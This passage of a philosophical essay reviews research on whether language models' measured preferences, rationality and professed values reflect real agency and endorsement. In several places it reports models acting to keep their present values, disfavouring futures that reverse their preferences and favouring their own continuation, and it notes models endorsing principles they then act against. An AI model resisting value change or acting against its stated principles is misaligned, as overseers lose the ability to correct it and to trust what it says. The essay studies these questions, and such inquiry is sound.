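Even a stable ranking might influence only a model's answers to questions about rankings. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. Then they gave each model a writing task, such as an essay or a grant abstract, and said that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, the outcome was one the model had ranked near the top, and in the other, one it had ranked near the bottom. Other language models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome each had been written for.

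Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompts in other ways, to make sure that the models could do better or worse and that the judges would notice:

| Prompt | Compared with | How often its text won |
|---|---|---|
| Prize is an outcome the model ranks high | Prize is an outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | No urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
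| Prize goes to a harmful cause | No cause named | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. They did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging did in 25, so the models were not already writing as well as they could. The sponsor did affect the models' work, which was worse when the cause was harmful.

Zhou and Ackerman changed the apparent effects of good writing, and the models wrote no differently. This experiment resembles the test for goals that Kenton and colleagues propose, and its result is evidence that the models were not trying to bring about the outcomes they had ranked highly. It doesn't make them means-end incoherent, because an agent can rank an outcome first without intending to produce it. For example, a person may sincerely prefer that a distant charity get a grant and still put no extra effort into an essay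 competition that would fund it.

Results from other experiments are more mixed. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models gave donation advice and refused requests in line with their measured preferences, but that these preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Persistence may be easier to influence than writing quality, or the preferences involved may be stronger. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences measured by standard questions with preferences inferred from strategic games. The models seemed to care more about their partner's payoff and the environment when answering questions than when playing.

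### Making mistakes and finishing tasks

If a model has a goal, or we give it one, we can ask how well it pursues it. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, distinguish between learning the wrong values and having the right ones but failing to produce the answers that best serve them. They measure the second failure as the difference in average utility between ideal answers and the model's own.

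The distinction is a good one, because an agent that buys a reprint after misreading the catalogue has made an error, while an agent that buys it to win approval has a different aim. The measure captures this distinction less well. For mathematics and programming, Qian and He give correct answers a utility of 1 and wrong ones 0, so a model's "irrationality" is just the proportion it gets wrong. One version of Qwen2.5 had an irrationality score of 0.062 on a standard set of mathematics problems and 0.885 on harder competition problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.431. But someone who can't solve a competition problem isn't irrational, because she intends to solve it and takes the best steps she can find.

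Another of their results is closer to irrationality in the ordinary sense. When they took a majority vote among 32 of a model's answers instead of 2, its score on the standard problems fell from 0.333 to 0.182. The model could often produce the right answer but failed to do so on a given attempt. Training meant to align a model's values with people's preferences also reduced its mistakes in mathematics, which suggests that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in practice.

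Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a much broader notion of rationality in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*. They test logic, common biases, attitudes to risk, and games, and find that models are fairly rational overall, especially larger ones. But the scores don't all measure the same thing. Betrayal counts as rational in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whereas cooperation counts as rational in the tests of "collective rationality".

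The research organisation METR measures AI models' competence at longer tasks by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements beyond that length unreliable with its present tasks.

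These results show impressive skill at finding means to an end. To finish such a task, an agent has to break it into steps, notice when one has failed and try something else without losing track of the purpose. But METR supplies the task and scores only whether the model completes it. A model would score the same whether it had carefully considered the task and thought it worthwhile, had no view about it, or thought it pointless but did it anyway. Similarly, Wallace's rum buyer could be good at finding a shop at midnight without endorsing the goal.

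### Grades of agency

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, offer a vocabulary for what such scores leave out. They argue that some AI systems may realistically come to matter morally in the near future, either because they are conscious or because they are "robustly" agentic, and they distinguish three grades of agency:

- **Intentional agency** is the ability to set and pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions.
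- **Reflective agency** adds the ability to endorse or reject those attitudes.
- **Rational agency** adds the ability to assess whether they are justified.

Greenspan's cat might reach the first grade. A person would reach the second if she preferred that one desire rather than another should move her but had no further standard for choosing between them. Frankfurt's rational wanton would not be a rational agent in the thick sense used here, however well he planned. Mara probably has all three abilities, even though she hasn't yet used the last two on her newspapers.

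Later work mostly divides agency up differently. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Dung lists goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of an agent's goals and the range of tasks it can handle. A system could score highly on either list without endorsing anything. Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. He thinks AI systems are unlikely to meet the demanding standard for moral agency. But the law already lets companies make contracts and bear duties, and it might treat AI systems similarly without anyone first establishing whether they approve of their ends.

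Sekatskaya uses a different standard for agency. She calls current models "emergent agents" because, in her view, they respond to reasons to some extent and act in ways that favour their own continuation. To become "genuine digital agents", they would also need continuity over time and a stable personality. This resembles Bratman's idea that policies speak for an agent because they connect what she does at different times. A model that expresses different values in a news article and a school essay would have trouble meeting these conditions, unless it was only adapting its writing to the task.

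### A document that asks for endorsement

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, its family of language models, describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic, which uses the document in training, gives reasons in it for most of what it asks of Claude. The company hopes Claude will examine these values and come to endorse them on reflection as its own, and says it wants to know where Claude disagrees.

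Anthropic does not want to rely on Claude's endorsement for one priority, which is that Claude not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. It explains its reasons and hopes that Claude will agree, but it wants the commitment to hold even if Claude rejects them. Korsgaard would find it puzzling that a commitment could hold without endorsement, but Wallace's book burner has such a commitment.

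The constitution also acknowledges that training Claude on the document shapes whether Claude endorses it, so Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that it has got the values right.

### What a statement of endorsement shows

That concession is about whether the values are good. A more basic question is whether a model that says it endorses its values has endorsed anything. Training could have given the model both a value and the ability to assess it, and the statement could report the result of that assessment. Training could also have given the model the value and a separate habit of praising it, or the habit without the value.

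How much we learn from a model's claim to endorse honesty depends on how likely it would be to make that claim if it were true and if it were false. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model endorses honesty. If it would claim to 99% of the time when it does and 90% of the time when it doesn't, the claim should raise our confidence only to about 52%. The more thoroughly developers train a model to express its approval, the closer together the two percentages will be.

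Upbringing shapes people's values and what they say about them too, and we don't usually dismiss a person's professed honesty because her parents taught her to value it. But we normally have other evidence, such as whether she tells the truth even when doing so puts her at a disadvantage. Beth, the philosopher whom brainwashers changed, worked at philosophy all weekend, so nobody doubted that she loved it, only whether her values were authentically her own. With a language model, we may have to establish that it has an attitude before we can ask whether the attitude's history matters.

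Asking the model more questions about itself is of limited use. Zhou, Wang and colleagues measure self-reflection by giving models a questionnaire designed for people, which asks how they think about their own thoughts and feelings. A high score shows only that a model describes itself as reflective, since it can learn from human writing how reflective people answer.

Mazeika and colleagues have a less direct measure, which resembles Frankfurt's idea of wanting one's desires to be a certain way. When a model preferred one outcome to another, they described a future in which that preference had reversed and tested how the model ranked that future. Larger models were more averse to futures that reversed their strong preferences. This is at least a preference about preferences, but a paperclip maximiser would have it too, without ever asking whether paperclips were worth making. In some tests,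 models have also acted to keep their present values, which they could do without ever having assessed them.

Comparing what models say with what they do would be more informative, and the results so far are discouraging. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) notes that Gu and colleagues (2025) found a substantial gap between the principles models state and the choices they make in concrete scenarios. Zhou and Ackerman cite similar findings by Xu and colleagues (2025), in which models often endorsed a position and then acted against it. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports that the values models express in short answers correlate only weakly with those they express in long ones. A brief endorsement may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would defend at length.

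A gap of this kind doesn't prove that the endorsement is empty. The rum buyer sincerely thinks he should stay at home, and his judgement shows in other ways, perhaps in his regret the next morning or in his asking a friend to keep the bottle. If a model's professed values affected only what it professed, there would be little reason to compare it to a weak-willed person.

Researchers can also test whether models can report on their own internal states at all. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activity associated with a particular idea to a model's internal processing, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the idea in about a fifth of trials. Lindsey knew the right answer because he had inserted the idea, and the model could not have worked it out from the conversation.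 Some self-reports therefore do depend on the internal states they describe, but noticing an idea is much simpler than knowing why one approves of a value.

Sekatskaya describes more recent work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found that Claude models do much of their multi-step reasoning in a shared internal workspace, where researchers can identify some of the concepts involved. This suggests a test that nobody could run on Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. When a model says that it endorses honesty because deception damages trust, researchers could look for the concept of trust in the workspace before it answers, remove it, and see whether the model still endorses honesty. If the model gave the same endorsement for the same stated reason, that reason would not explain the endorsement. If its endorsement weakened and it also became more likely to deceive, its statement would have some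 connection to how it evaluates honesty and how it acts.
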